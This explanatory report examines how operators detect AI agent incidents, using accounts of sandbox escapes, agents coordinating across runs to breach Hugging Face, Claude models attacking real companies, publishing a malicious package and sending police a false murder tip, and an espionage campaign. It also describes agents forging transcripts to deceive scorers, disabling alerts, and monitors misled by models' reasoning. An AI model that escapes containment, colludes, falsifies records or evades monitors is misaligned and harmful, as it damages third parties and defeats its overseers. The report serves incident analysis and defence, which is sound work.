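In September 2026, during a training run, a model used DNS, which translates internet names into addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that the team could investigate while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning to strengthen the isolation. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according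 to The Tribune.

This is better evidence than a test on old data, such as OpenAI's replay of the July attack, because the monitors had to work in real time. But it is one case, and it happened in the kind of work for which OpenAI pages staff day and night. OpenAI would not have paged anyone for the same behaviour by an internal Codex agent. Eighteen minutes is fast by the standards of the earlier sections, but the model had reached the internet before anyone could respond.

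An agent can also stop alerts from arriving. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied this to monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts. An operator can guard against such mistakes by keeping alert settings, like log records, out of the agent's reach.

### Flags during training

If flags lowered a model's reward during training, they could discourage misconduct, but they could also discourage reasoning that openly describes it. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting their rewards but no longer revealed this in their reasoning.

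OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example, and keeps the example in the training data. The monitors run separately, so training doesn't have to wait for an investigation. Leaving the reward unchanged removes a direct incentive to hide misconduct, but a flagged action also keeps any high reward it earned. OpenAI can respond by changing the task or the training environment so that the exploit no longer earns a high reward.

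OpenAI also tracks how the flag rate changes during training. A rising rate can reveal a new behaviour and may lead the company to change or pause the run. If the rate falls, the model may have stopped misbehaving or become harder to monitor.

### The version for customers

OpenAI also runs a version of the system for outside customers whose agents use its most capable models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that the system checks whether an agent correctly interprets its instructions in consequential situations, such as when it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system can stop the conversation, and the customer can have alerts sent to its own security team. Cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's staff.

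Coverage depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. For some requests, OpenAI can monitor the conversation and stop it, while for others it can only send alerts. The system does not cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface, though other safety checks apply to them. OpenAI also respects no-retention agreements, which can limit the context available to the monitors.

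The guide stresses that a flag doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule. The check runs after the agent acts, so stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action.

For each alert, customers can retrieve a category of concern and the identifiers of the affected request and response, but no transcript or full investigation report. Under a no-retention agreement, the category may also be missing. Even if OpenAI reports that it blocked the request, the agent may not have stopped. To find out what happened, the office manager's firm would have to match the identifiers with its own decision records. OpenAI advises customers to preserve such records because its alerts don't provide a complete audit history.

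## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face: connecting separate runs

An operator can't tell from an alert about one run how many other runs were involved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the runs separate, but agents from hundreds of them worked together.

Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) reconstructs the events and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR staff and one Redwood Research staff member spent working at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information.

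In the ExploitGym test, an agent is given software with a known weakness and has to produce a working attack on it. OpenAI started tens of thousands of runs, each in an environment without direct internet access. The agents could all install software from an internal package store, and agents discovered they could leave messages there by writing them as folder names. METR counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

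### The records at each stage

The first signs appeared during training, two months before the attack. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's report, except for the date Hugging Face shut the agents out, which comes from METR.

| Date (2026) | Event | Records | Who looked at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | A run leaves a note in the store asking other runs for a missing file | Transcript; the note | OpenAI mentions nobody |
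| 26 May | Runs reach the internet through the store | Transcripts; more notes | An internal team noticed notes and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Runs gain administrator access to the store and scan the internal network | Security alert about the scan | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the store unavailable | Outage alert; the store's accounts and settings | Responders found an unauthorised administrator and took the store offline |
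| 8 July | After a rebuild, new runs reach the internet and start new boards | Transcripts; folder names | OpenAI mentions nobody |
| 10 July | A run posts Hugging Face credentials that it found on the internet | Transcript; the post | OpenAI mentions nobody |
| 11–13 July | Runs break into Hugging Face | Transcripts; the board; Hugging Face's own records | Hugging Face, which shut the agents out on 13 July |
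| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | The public disclosure | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Runs break into more of OpenAI's own systems | Security alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests within six hours |
| 20 July | The two companies compare their findings | Credentials and account names | Both companies |

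OpenAI learned that its agents were probably responsible nine days after the first breach on 11 July. The detection delay is 69 days if measured from the first note in May.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem three times before the breach. On 5 and 6 July, responders repaired the weakness that had given agents administrator access, but runs could still communicate through the rebuilt store. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the following afternoon the agents had a new message board.

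Agents wrote in their reasoning that they had found other agents, and many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A monitor could have flagged such a run without comparing it with any other, but OpenAI wasn't yet running its reasoning monitors on these tests. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered telling a human and none that actually told one.

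However, one transcript couldn't show how far the activity had spread. The run that posted the credentials on 10 July contains no record of which other runs later used them. One transcript also couldn't show why the agents as a group attacked Hugging Face. METR had a language model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about how the test scored them, and about 30% as mainly seeking answers or other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Someone who had read only one transcript could have concluded either that the agents wanted scoring information or that they wanted solutions.

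Some transcripts were also incomplete or false. Resets of the agents' environments erased stretches of activity. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), agents tampered with the tool system so that the transcript showed a false command or result. METR saw only small tests of this, and the agents' written reasoning described a plan to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

The board was a separate record, so it helped fill gaps in the transcripts. METR traced two messages to an agent whose transcript no longer showed it writing them. In its later reasoning, the agent had remarked on messages under its own name that it didn't remember sending.

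### Signs that appear when someone joins the runs

The clearest sign was that many runs wrote to the same place. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, not counting files. Isolated runs should not be writing to one folder and reading each other's entries, so this was stronger evidence than the mere presence of an odd folder in a package store, which could be a stray test. An operator can see this pattern without understanding the messages.

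Agents also began their messages with the same two letters, probably because this moved the messages to the top of the store's listing. About 1.2 million of the 20 million entries in that part of the store started with these letters, and most of those were fragments of larger files.

Repeated content is better evidence of contact between two runs when it is unlikely to arise twice by chance. Agents in separate runs may independently come up with the same trick, but not the same 40-character password. They may still both find the password on a public web page, as could have happened with the first Hugging Face credentials. The credentials that agents later took from inside Hugging Face had no public source, so finding one of them in two runs would be strong evidence of contact.

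Another sign was a task that no model had solved. According to OpenAI, 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks have never been solved, and some of these may be impossible. These 22% of tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If the log records each run's task and that task's past success rate, an operator can use them to decide which runs to read first.

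The earliest sign was that agents probed systems outside their task more and more often as a training run went on. OpenAI found this when it later reviewed the run, which had contributed to the research model. A single case can look like persistence, and it earned a reward if the task succeeded. Someone had to count the cases over many runs to see the rise.

In the same review, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between runs stayed fairly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A cumulative-sum test on all unauthorised messages would probably have missed this rise, but a separate score for serious ones could have raised an alarm.

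### Runs and resources as a network

An operator can look for such contact directly by drawing a network in which each run is a point and so is each resource, such as a file, folder, database table or outside server. A line joins a run to every resource it touches. Two runs belong to the same group if a path of lines connects them, even if they never touched the same resource. The operator then looks for groups that shouldn't exist if the runs are isolated.

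Suppose that six runs of the purchasing agent work for six different firms and that none may pass information to another. The log shows that they used three resources:

| Run | Price list | Notes folder | File-sharing page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read 09:00 | Wrote 09:05 | |
| B | Read 09:10 | Read 09:20 | |
| C | Read 09:15 | Read 09:30 | Wrote 09:40 |
| D | Read 09:50 | | Read 10:10 |
| E | Read 09:55 | | |
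| F | Read 10:00 | | |

The analysis takes four steps:

1. Draw the lines. The price list connects all six runs, so at first there is one large group.
2. Remove resources that no run can change. If agents can only read the price list, they can't use it to leave messages. This leaves A, B, C and D in one group, with E and F alone.
3. Check direction and time. Information can pass from one run to another only if the first writes before the second reads. It could have gone from A to B, from A to C, and from C to D. It could also have gone from A to D by way of C, although A and D share no resource except the price list.
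4. Remove permitted contact, such as a run that started another run to help it. There is none here, so the operator should read the transcripts of all four runs.

If D had read the page at 09:35, before C wrote to it, D would not be in the group. The network shows only that information could have passed between runs. To find out whether it did, the analyst has to check whether a later run used something an earlier one left behind.

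The method needs these fields from every run:

- the run number and any parent run
- the exact name of the resource, including outside network destinations
- whether the run read or wrote, and when
- a hash of what it read or wrote, to find copies
- which runs may communicate

Several of these fields caused trouble in the OpenAI case. Until early July, many runs shared one credential for the package store. If a store's log identifies users only by credential, all six runs in the example appear as one point and can't be told apart, so they can't be connected.

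METR therefore depended on matching the board's messages to transcripts. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, its search matched 93 to the exact action that wrote them and 99 to the run that was probably responsible. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. In the example, an error of just over half an hour could make D's reading appear to come before C's writing.

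### Links through resources that everyone uses

Popular resources create many false links. If m runs touch a resource, it connects

m × (m − 1) / 2

pairs of runs. A price list that 10,000 runs read connects about 50 million pairs, none of which needs an explanation. Less popular resources cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If one run in 1,000 happens to consult the same public web page, ten of the 10,000 runs do so and the page connects 45 pairs.

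A common remedy is to give rare resources more weight. Search engines do something similar with rare words. If N is the number of runs, each link can have the weight

weight = ln(N / m)

In the example, the price list gets a weight of ln(6/6) = 0, the notes folder ln(6/3) = 0.69, and the file-sharing page ln(6/2) = 1.10. Comparing runs on the same task also helps, because two agents with the same assignment have good reason to look up the same obscure page.

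Both remedies should be applied to individual folders rather than whole systems. Every run in OpenAI's test could use the package store, so an analyst who treated the store as one resource would have given it a weight near zero and discarded the only link that mattered. If 1,200 of 30,000 runs used the folder that served as the board, that folder's weight would be ln(25), or about 3.2. It also matters that the runs wrote to the folder, because the store was meant to supply packages.

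In METR's investigation, searching for a resource the agents shared turned up activity that searching for signs of the break-in had missed. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for transcripts that mentioned the board's location and found 1,196, partly overlapping with the first set. METR estimates that the agents in the combined set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main board.

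The two figures aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because the second search returned four times as many transcripts and looked for the board itself. That search could also miss agents that communicated only outside the board. But it required no description of the attack, which makes it more useful when the operator doesn't yet know what the runs are doing.

Connecting runs first also leaves less to read. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse these transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, or roughly $300 per transcript. The model made errors that METR sometimes noticed only much later. METR also couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident.

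### OpenAI's replay

After the incident, OpenAI examined how its newer monitors, described in the previous section, would have handled the same activity. According to OpenAI, they would have paged the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is evidence that the transcripts contained enough to justify an alert. It also suggests that nobody needed to connect runs to notice the first misconduct, although the alert wouldn't have shown how many agents were involved.

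The lead time depends on what counts as the escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert 30 minutes after the first event would have come 76 hours before the second. The replay therefore probably counts from a later escape, on the night of 9 July. If so, the figures don't show whether the monitors would have caught the earlier one.

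Detecting an incident in a replay is weaker evidence that a monitor works than detecting one live. OpenAI knew what had happened when it expanded its monitoring, and it acknowledges in its report that hindsight improved its reviews of past runs. A monitor that recognises a known attack may miss the next one if the agents use different methods. OpenAI also chose this case because something had gone wrong, so the result can't show how often the monitors would succeed across incidents.

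The report gives no count of false alerts for the replay either. Suppose OpenAI had 30,000 runs under way and the monitors wrongly flagged 0.1% of them. The first escape would then have been one real alert among about 30 false ones. By 11 July, with hundreds of runs in the attack, real alerts would have far outnumbered false ones. The early alert that OpenAI's claim depends on would therefore have been the hardest to pick out.

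A correct alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, responders received a correct alert and traced it to the message board, but the test continued. A replay can't reproduce that decision, because everyone now knows what the board led to. When such an alert arrives, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A replay would be more convincing if the operator finalized the monitor's instructions before running it on all traffic from the period, including harmless runs. Reviewers who don't know which alerts belong to the incident could then judge the alerts in order, using only the records available at each moment. This would measure false alarms and some of the delay from human review. METR didn't assess OpenAI's planned remedies because they were outside the scope of its investigation.

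### Teams and companies that each see a part

In the analysis of the six runs, one person could see the whole log. Suppose instead that one team watches A and B, a second watches C, and a third watches D, E and F. The first team can find the link from A to B. The second sees one run that reads a folder and writes to a web page, and the third sees one run that reads the page. Three of the four possible routes cross a boundary between teams, so nobody sees the chain from A to D.

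Similarly, OpenAI had most of the relevant facts before the attack on Hugging Face, but different people held them. An internal team had seen notes in May, and security responders had found the message board in June. In July, responders treated the damage to the store as a security breach.

The boundary between the companies caused further delay. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim of the attack by OpenAI's agents. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found and reported Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face's own investigation had already led it to replace two of these credentials, and had also turned up the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same account at the outside service. The companies had in effect connected their records through shared resources, which required both to have exact names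 and values.

More organisations will face this problem if their agents deal with each other directly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents share. Their examples are hypothetical:

- One organisation controls every agent, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims. It can connect all the runs if its teams pool their logs.
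- Several organisations place agents in a shared marketplace under agreed rules. Each can inspect its own agents, but none controls the whole.
- Agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. An organisation may not even know whose agent it is dealing with.

Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. One risk they list is that agents could evade monitoring by hiding messages in innocent-looking content. Even if nobody can read the message, the network method can reveal that two runs used the same unusual resource, but only if someone holds the records of both runs.

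In a hypothetical marketplace, the office manager's firm would have its purchasing agent's reasoning, and the supplier would have its sales agent's. The marketplace operator would see what both agents posted but not their reasoning. If the sales agent hid instructions in a product description and the purchasing agent followed them, the buyer's log would show an odd order, while the supplier's log would show an ordinary sale. If several firms reported their odd orders to the operator, it could notice that all of them followed a visit to the same product page.

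The firms could make such comparisons without handing over their full logs. If they all hashed the names of resources with the same secret key, a party they trust could look for matches. The firms would also have to agree in advance on who investigates a match and who may stop the agents involved.

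## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts: finding old incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its transcripts for runs that had reached the internet from environments meant to be sealed. Anthropic had no alert identifying any particular run. It could do the search only because it generally keeps the transcripts of its evaluations. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it would have lost the transcripts from January and April, which held two of the four incidents it found.

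### The July review and the batch it missed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, the second day of the review, staff had found three incidents across six runs. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to their prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open in environments built by Irregular, an outside company.

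- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
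- An internal research model broke into a third company's application after its own target had shut down. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident. The July review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and Anthropic wanted to publish quickly. The search missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

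The batch contained a run from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a second misconfiguration stopped the command from working. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

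The search missed this incident in July because the run was not in the inventory, the list of runs to examine. A more accurate monitor would not have found it, because the monitor would never have received the transcript. The number of incidents found doesn't show whether there is such a gap, since a search could find three incidents whether it covered every relevant run or only half of them.

An operator can compare the inventory with an independent list of runs, as described earlier. In this case, it could also have used the first finding to look for related runs. All four incidents happened in environments that Irregular had built, and the January run used the same route to the internet as the research model's run. Once staff knew that one of these environments could reach the internet, they could have listed all runs in Irregular's environments, regardless of date. This is only possible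 if the log records which environment each run used and who built it.

The January run also left a much simpler sign, a failed abort command. Software can record that error without interpreting what the agent is doing, and an alert rule could have notified a person while the run was still going.

### From 481 million transcripts to seven runs

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with reinforcement learning runs, logs of subagents (agents that other agents start), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

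| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts scanned | 481 million | |
| Flagged for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 1.9% |
| Runs in the four incidents | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |

In July, six of 141,006 runs belonged to an incident, or about one in 23,500. In the wider set, one in 69 million did. Because Anthropic searched almost everything, it no longer had to guess which runs mattered, but incident runs were about 2,900 times rarer than in the July set.

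A broad first test suited this search because an agent can't attack an outside system over the internet without contacting it. A test for contact includes every such attack, as long as the transcript shows the contact. It doesn't require a definition of harm or depend on what the agent wrote about its aims. Network addresses also have a fixed format, so a program can find them reliably, unlike the refusals that Dubois and colleagues tried to count by searching for "sorry".

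False alarms at this stage did little harm because Claude read the flagged transcripts next. The first scan reduced the number Claude had to read by a factor of 52, to 9.2 million. But Claude can't have studied each one as closely as METR studied the Hugging Face transcripts. METR's analysis cost roughly $300 per transcript, and at that price analyzing 9.2 million would cost about $2.8 billion.

The second stage needed a much lower false-positive rate than the first. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have had to read about 9,200 harmless transcripts to find seven harmful ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts people read. It says the scan found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which suggests that Claude also found less severe ones. If Claude ranks cases by severity, reviewers can start with the worst and stop when the cases become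 clearly minor.

The same first test would be nearly useless for agents that are supposed to go online. The purchasing agent contacts a supplier in every run that places an order, so the test would flag all of those runs.

### What finding nothing more means

The scan supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the transcripts in the inventory probably do not contain many more incidents that resemble the known ones and are as severe. The scan found all four known incidents again, which a scan with a true-positive rate below 47% would do less than 5% of the time. Even at a rate of 47%, if five more such incidents existed, the scan would have found at least one of them about 96% of the time.

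This calculation assumes that the four incidents were a fair test, but they may not have been, because Anthropic's staff already knew about them when they designed the wider scan. A better test would use incidents unknown to the people who write the scan's instructions, or artificial ones that a separate team has hidden among the transcripts.

The conclusion also doesn't cover runs outside the 481 million transcripts or contact that left no trace in a transcript, such as an upload by a script the agent started.

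An operator with network logs can measure this second gap by checking them for outside connections in a random sample of unflagged runs. A moderate sample is informative because internet contact is far more common than harm. If none of 10,000 sampled runs had an outside connection, the operator could be 95% confident that at most 3 in 10,000 of all unflagged runs did, or about 142,000 runs. In that case, even if only half of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts involved contact, the first scan would have caught at least 97% of all runs with contact.

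### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The next table gives the detection delays. It includes a later case in which Claude sent the police a false tip about a murder.

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Detection delay | Had those affected noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth incident (early Opus 4.6) | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months | Not stated |
| First three incidents (the earliest) | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 85 to 114 days | Two organisations had not; the third is unknown |
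| False homicide tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | No |

Anthropic notified the organisations in the first three incidents on 27 July, and had reached two of them by the time it published its report. Neither those two organisations nor the police had noticed anything. An operator that waits for victims to complain would not have learned of any of the three cases. This is a more severe form of the label delay in card fraud.

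Automatic defences did react in two cases. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, and the police website's tip was marked as spam. Both reactions limited the damage, but neither showed that an Anthropic model was responsible. To trace the package back to a run, PyPI and Anthropic would have had to compare records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but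 didn't rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after finding the case and 81 days after it happened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police then found the submission in the website's records. Those records, which neither the model nor Anthropic controlled, confirmed the event.

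Anthropic had published the results of its wide scan on 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the tip. The tip doesn't contradict those results, because Anthropic had claimed only that it found nothing as severe as the four break-ins. The published accounts don't show whether the run was outside the inventory, Claude missed it, or Claude rated it as minor.

Every run of that process used the web, so signs of internet access could not have singled out this one. A field recording whether each request read a page or sent data to it would have been more useful. Staff could then have listed all the forms the agent had submitted and checked whether it should have submitted any.

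### Monitors misled by stated reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The classifiers that block hacking by customers flagged all three within the first 7,000 tokens. This is weak evidence that they can detect an escape, since the prompt described an offensive exercise and the classifiers would presumably flag harmless runs of the same exercise too. For this reason, Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations.

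Claude Code's auto mode and Anthropic's offline monitor gave more informative results. The offline monitor reviews transcripts afterwards, normally including the model's reasoning, and looks mainly for sabotage and extreme recklessness.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 7% of actions | Blocks 55% of actions |
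| Offline monitor, with reasoning | Flags about 1% of actions; would probably miss the incident | Flags the incident | Flags about 50% of actions in the attack |
| Offline monitor, without reasoning | Flags about 50% of actions | Flags nothing | Not reported |

The offline monitor failed on the incident that worries Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no one could be harmed. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the prompts, tool calls and results, without the model's reasoning, the share of actions it flagged rose about fiftyfold.

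Removing the research model's reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor caught that incident only because the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had attacked a real company. Without this admission, the transcript looked like an ordinary exercise. An operator could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run flags the transcript. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce the false alarms from both runs.

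The 1% figure is unclear because Anthropic doesn't explain how many flagged actions count as a caught incident. The Mythos 5 transcript has about 1,880 actions, so 1% would be around 19 flags, and an operator who reviewed every flagged action might have found the attack. But a run that long produces flags even when it is harmless. At the false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call that Anthropic reported for auto mode, 1,880 harmless actions would produce seven or eight flags.

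Further experiments showed that the written reasoning matched the evidence poorly. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, without the preceding context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly described the evidence as real for only 1% of actions. For the research model, while it was trying to find out where it was, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

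A monitor that reads the whole transcript also reads the context that skewed the agent's interpretation of the evidence. An operator can avoid this by storing tool results in a separate field and having a monitor assess each result without the rest of the transcript.

The stated belief also had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model settled on its plan and inserted evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unmistakable statement that a server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

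Anthropic made a mistake similar to the monitor's. In July, it reported that Claude "believed" the real systems were part of the exercise, and it treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. It withdrew this account in September because it had relied only on what the model wrote. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness.

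The UK's AI Security Institute observed similar behaviour in a separate test, for which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and often treated real targets as simulated. It continued even after staff told it that the target was a real person outside the test. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, the institute warns that such reasoning can make harmful actions look harmless and so weaken any monitoring that relies on the model's reasoning.

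### Checking reasoning against network records

An operator can check whether a server is real without relying on the agent's opinion. Suppose a firm tests its purchasing agent with invented suppliers, and the agent describes an order for eight chairs as "only a test" in its reasoning. If the network gateway shows that the order went to the real server of supplier S-114, the supplier has received a real order, however the agent described it.

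To use this comparison, the operator records in advance which destinations each run may contact. The gateway logs every destination the run contacts, and a rule raises an alert for any that isn't on the list. For an evaluation without internet access, any outside address triggers the alert.

Such a rule could have given early warning of the Mythos 5 incident. The agent reached the internet at about action 30 and published the malicious package at about action 1,400. Each of the seven runs lasted at least ten hours, so if the actions were evenly spaced, the alert would have come more than seven hours before the agent published the package.

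The Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely left far less time to intervene. The agent found the real company at action 1,816 and began downloading its users' email addresses at action 1,841. A person would probably have responded too late, so the gateway would have had to block the connection.

Where the recorder sits also matters. The research model reached the internet through the practice machines it was supposed to attack, so a recorder on the agent's own machine would have shown only connections to permitted targets. To see the internet connections, the operator needs records from the outer edge of the whole environment, which in this case another company had built.

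Network records are less conclusive in tests that need internet access, because many outside destinations are legitimate. An analyst has to find out who owns each one and whether the exercise includes it. The agent's reasoning is still useful for that investigation, as long as the analyst treats it as a claim to check.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adopts much of this approach. It asks outside evaluators to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during each test, and to give the monitor a description of what the test allows. It also asks them to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. In at least two of the four incidents, the agent had lost contact with its target before it attacked anyone else.

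Anthropic also built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that these blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It built the monitors after the incidents, so this result has the same weakness as OpenAI's replay.

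### Questions from Congress and the police

In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, called Anthropic's earlier answers insufficient. He asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluation environments, who was responsible for reading them, and whether anyone had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July. He also asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

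The assessment of 9 September answered the last question by disclosing the fourth incident. It also released the Mythos 5 transcript and gave the results of experiments that Casar had asked about. It doesn't mention network logs. In July, Anthropic had conceded that it and Irregular "could have reviewed evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly", which suggests that some logs existed but leaves unclear who was meant to read them.

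Casar also objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic stresses that it found them in a voluntary review, before any victim complained. Both can be true, because the review began only after another company's disclosure. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its monitoring neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For these it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, which can easily miss a handful of runs.

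The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". Anthropic responded with a report on 9 October about unintended actions by its models. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists the kinds of action the report covers: exploiting basic coding flaws, submitting forms, getting around requirements for tokens or fees, and using short web addresses to evade other limits. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal effect on the world.

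The report attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic shut down the process that produced the tip and switched off internet access for all internal testing until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* adds that new tools blocked all the described actions when Anthropic tested them again. These measures address future incidents but don't explain why 72 days passed before anyone found the tip, or why nine more passed before the police heard of it.

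The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* raises a wider problem with duties to report incidents. These duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and Anthropic's search shows how much work it can take to find out. A company that never searches its old logs has less to report than one that does. Requiring companies to keep an inventory of runs and search it regularly would reduce the advantage of not searching.

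Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation of all four incidents by METR, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can therefore check the inventory, which nobody can do from Anthropic's published totals. Two METR publications from the same autumn are separate from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on that risk report, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR study of Anthropic's research.

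## Misuse spread over many accounts: monitoring people who adapt

The previous three sections covered companies monitoring their own agents. An outside customer who misuses an agent can open a new account after a ban, use many accounts at once, or change whatever triggered the alert. Anthropic has reported a cyber espionage operation by such customers, as well as campaigns that copied Claude's answers on a large scale to train rival models.

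### An espionage operation in small tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

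The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and tracked the overall attack outside Claude's sessions. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. A reviewer who read one session could easily have taken it for an ordinary security check. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group sent several requests per second, faster than any person could work.

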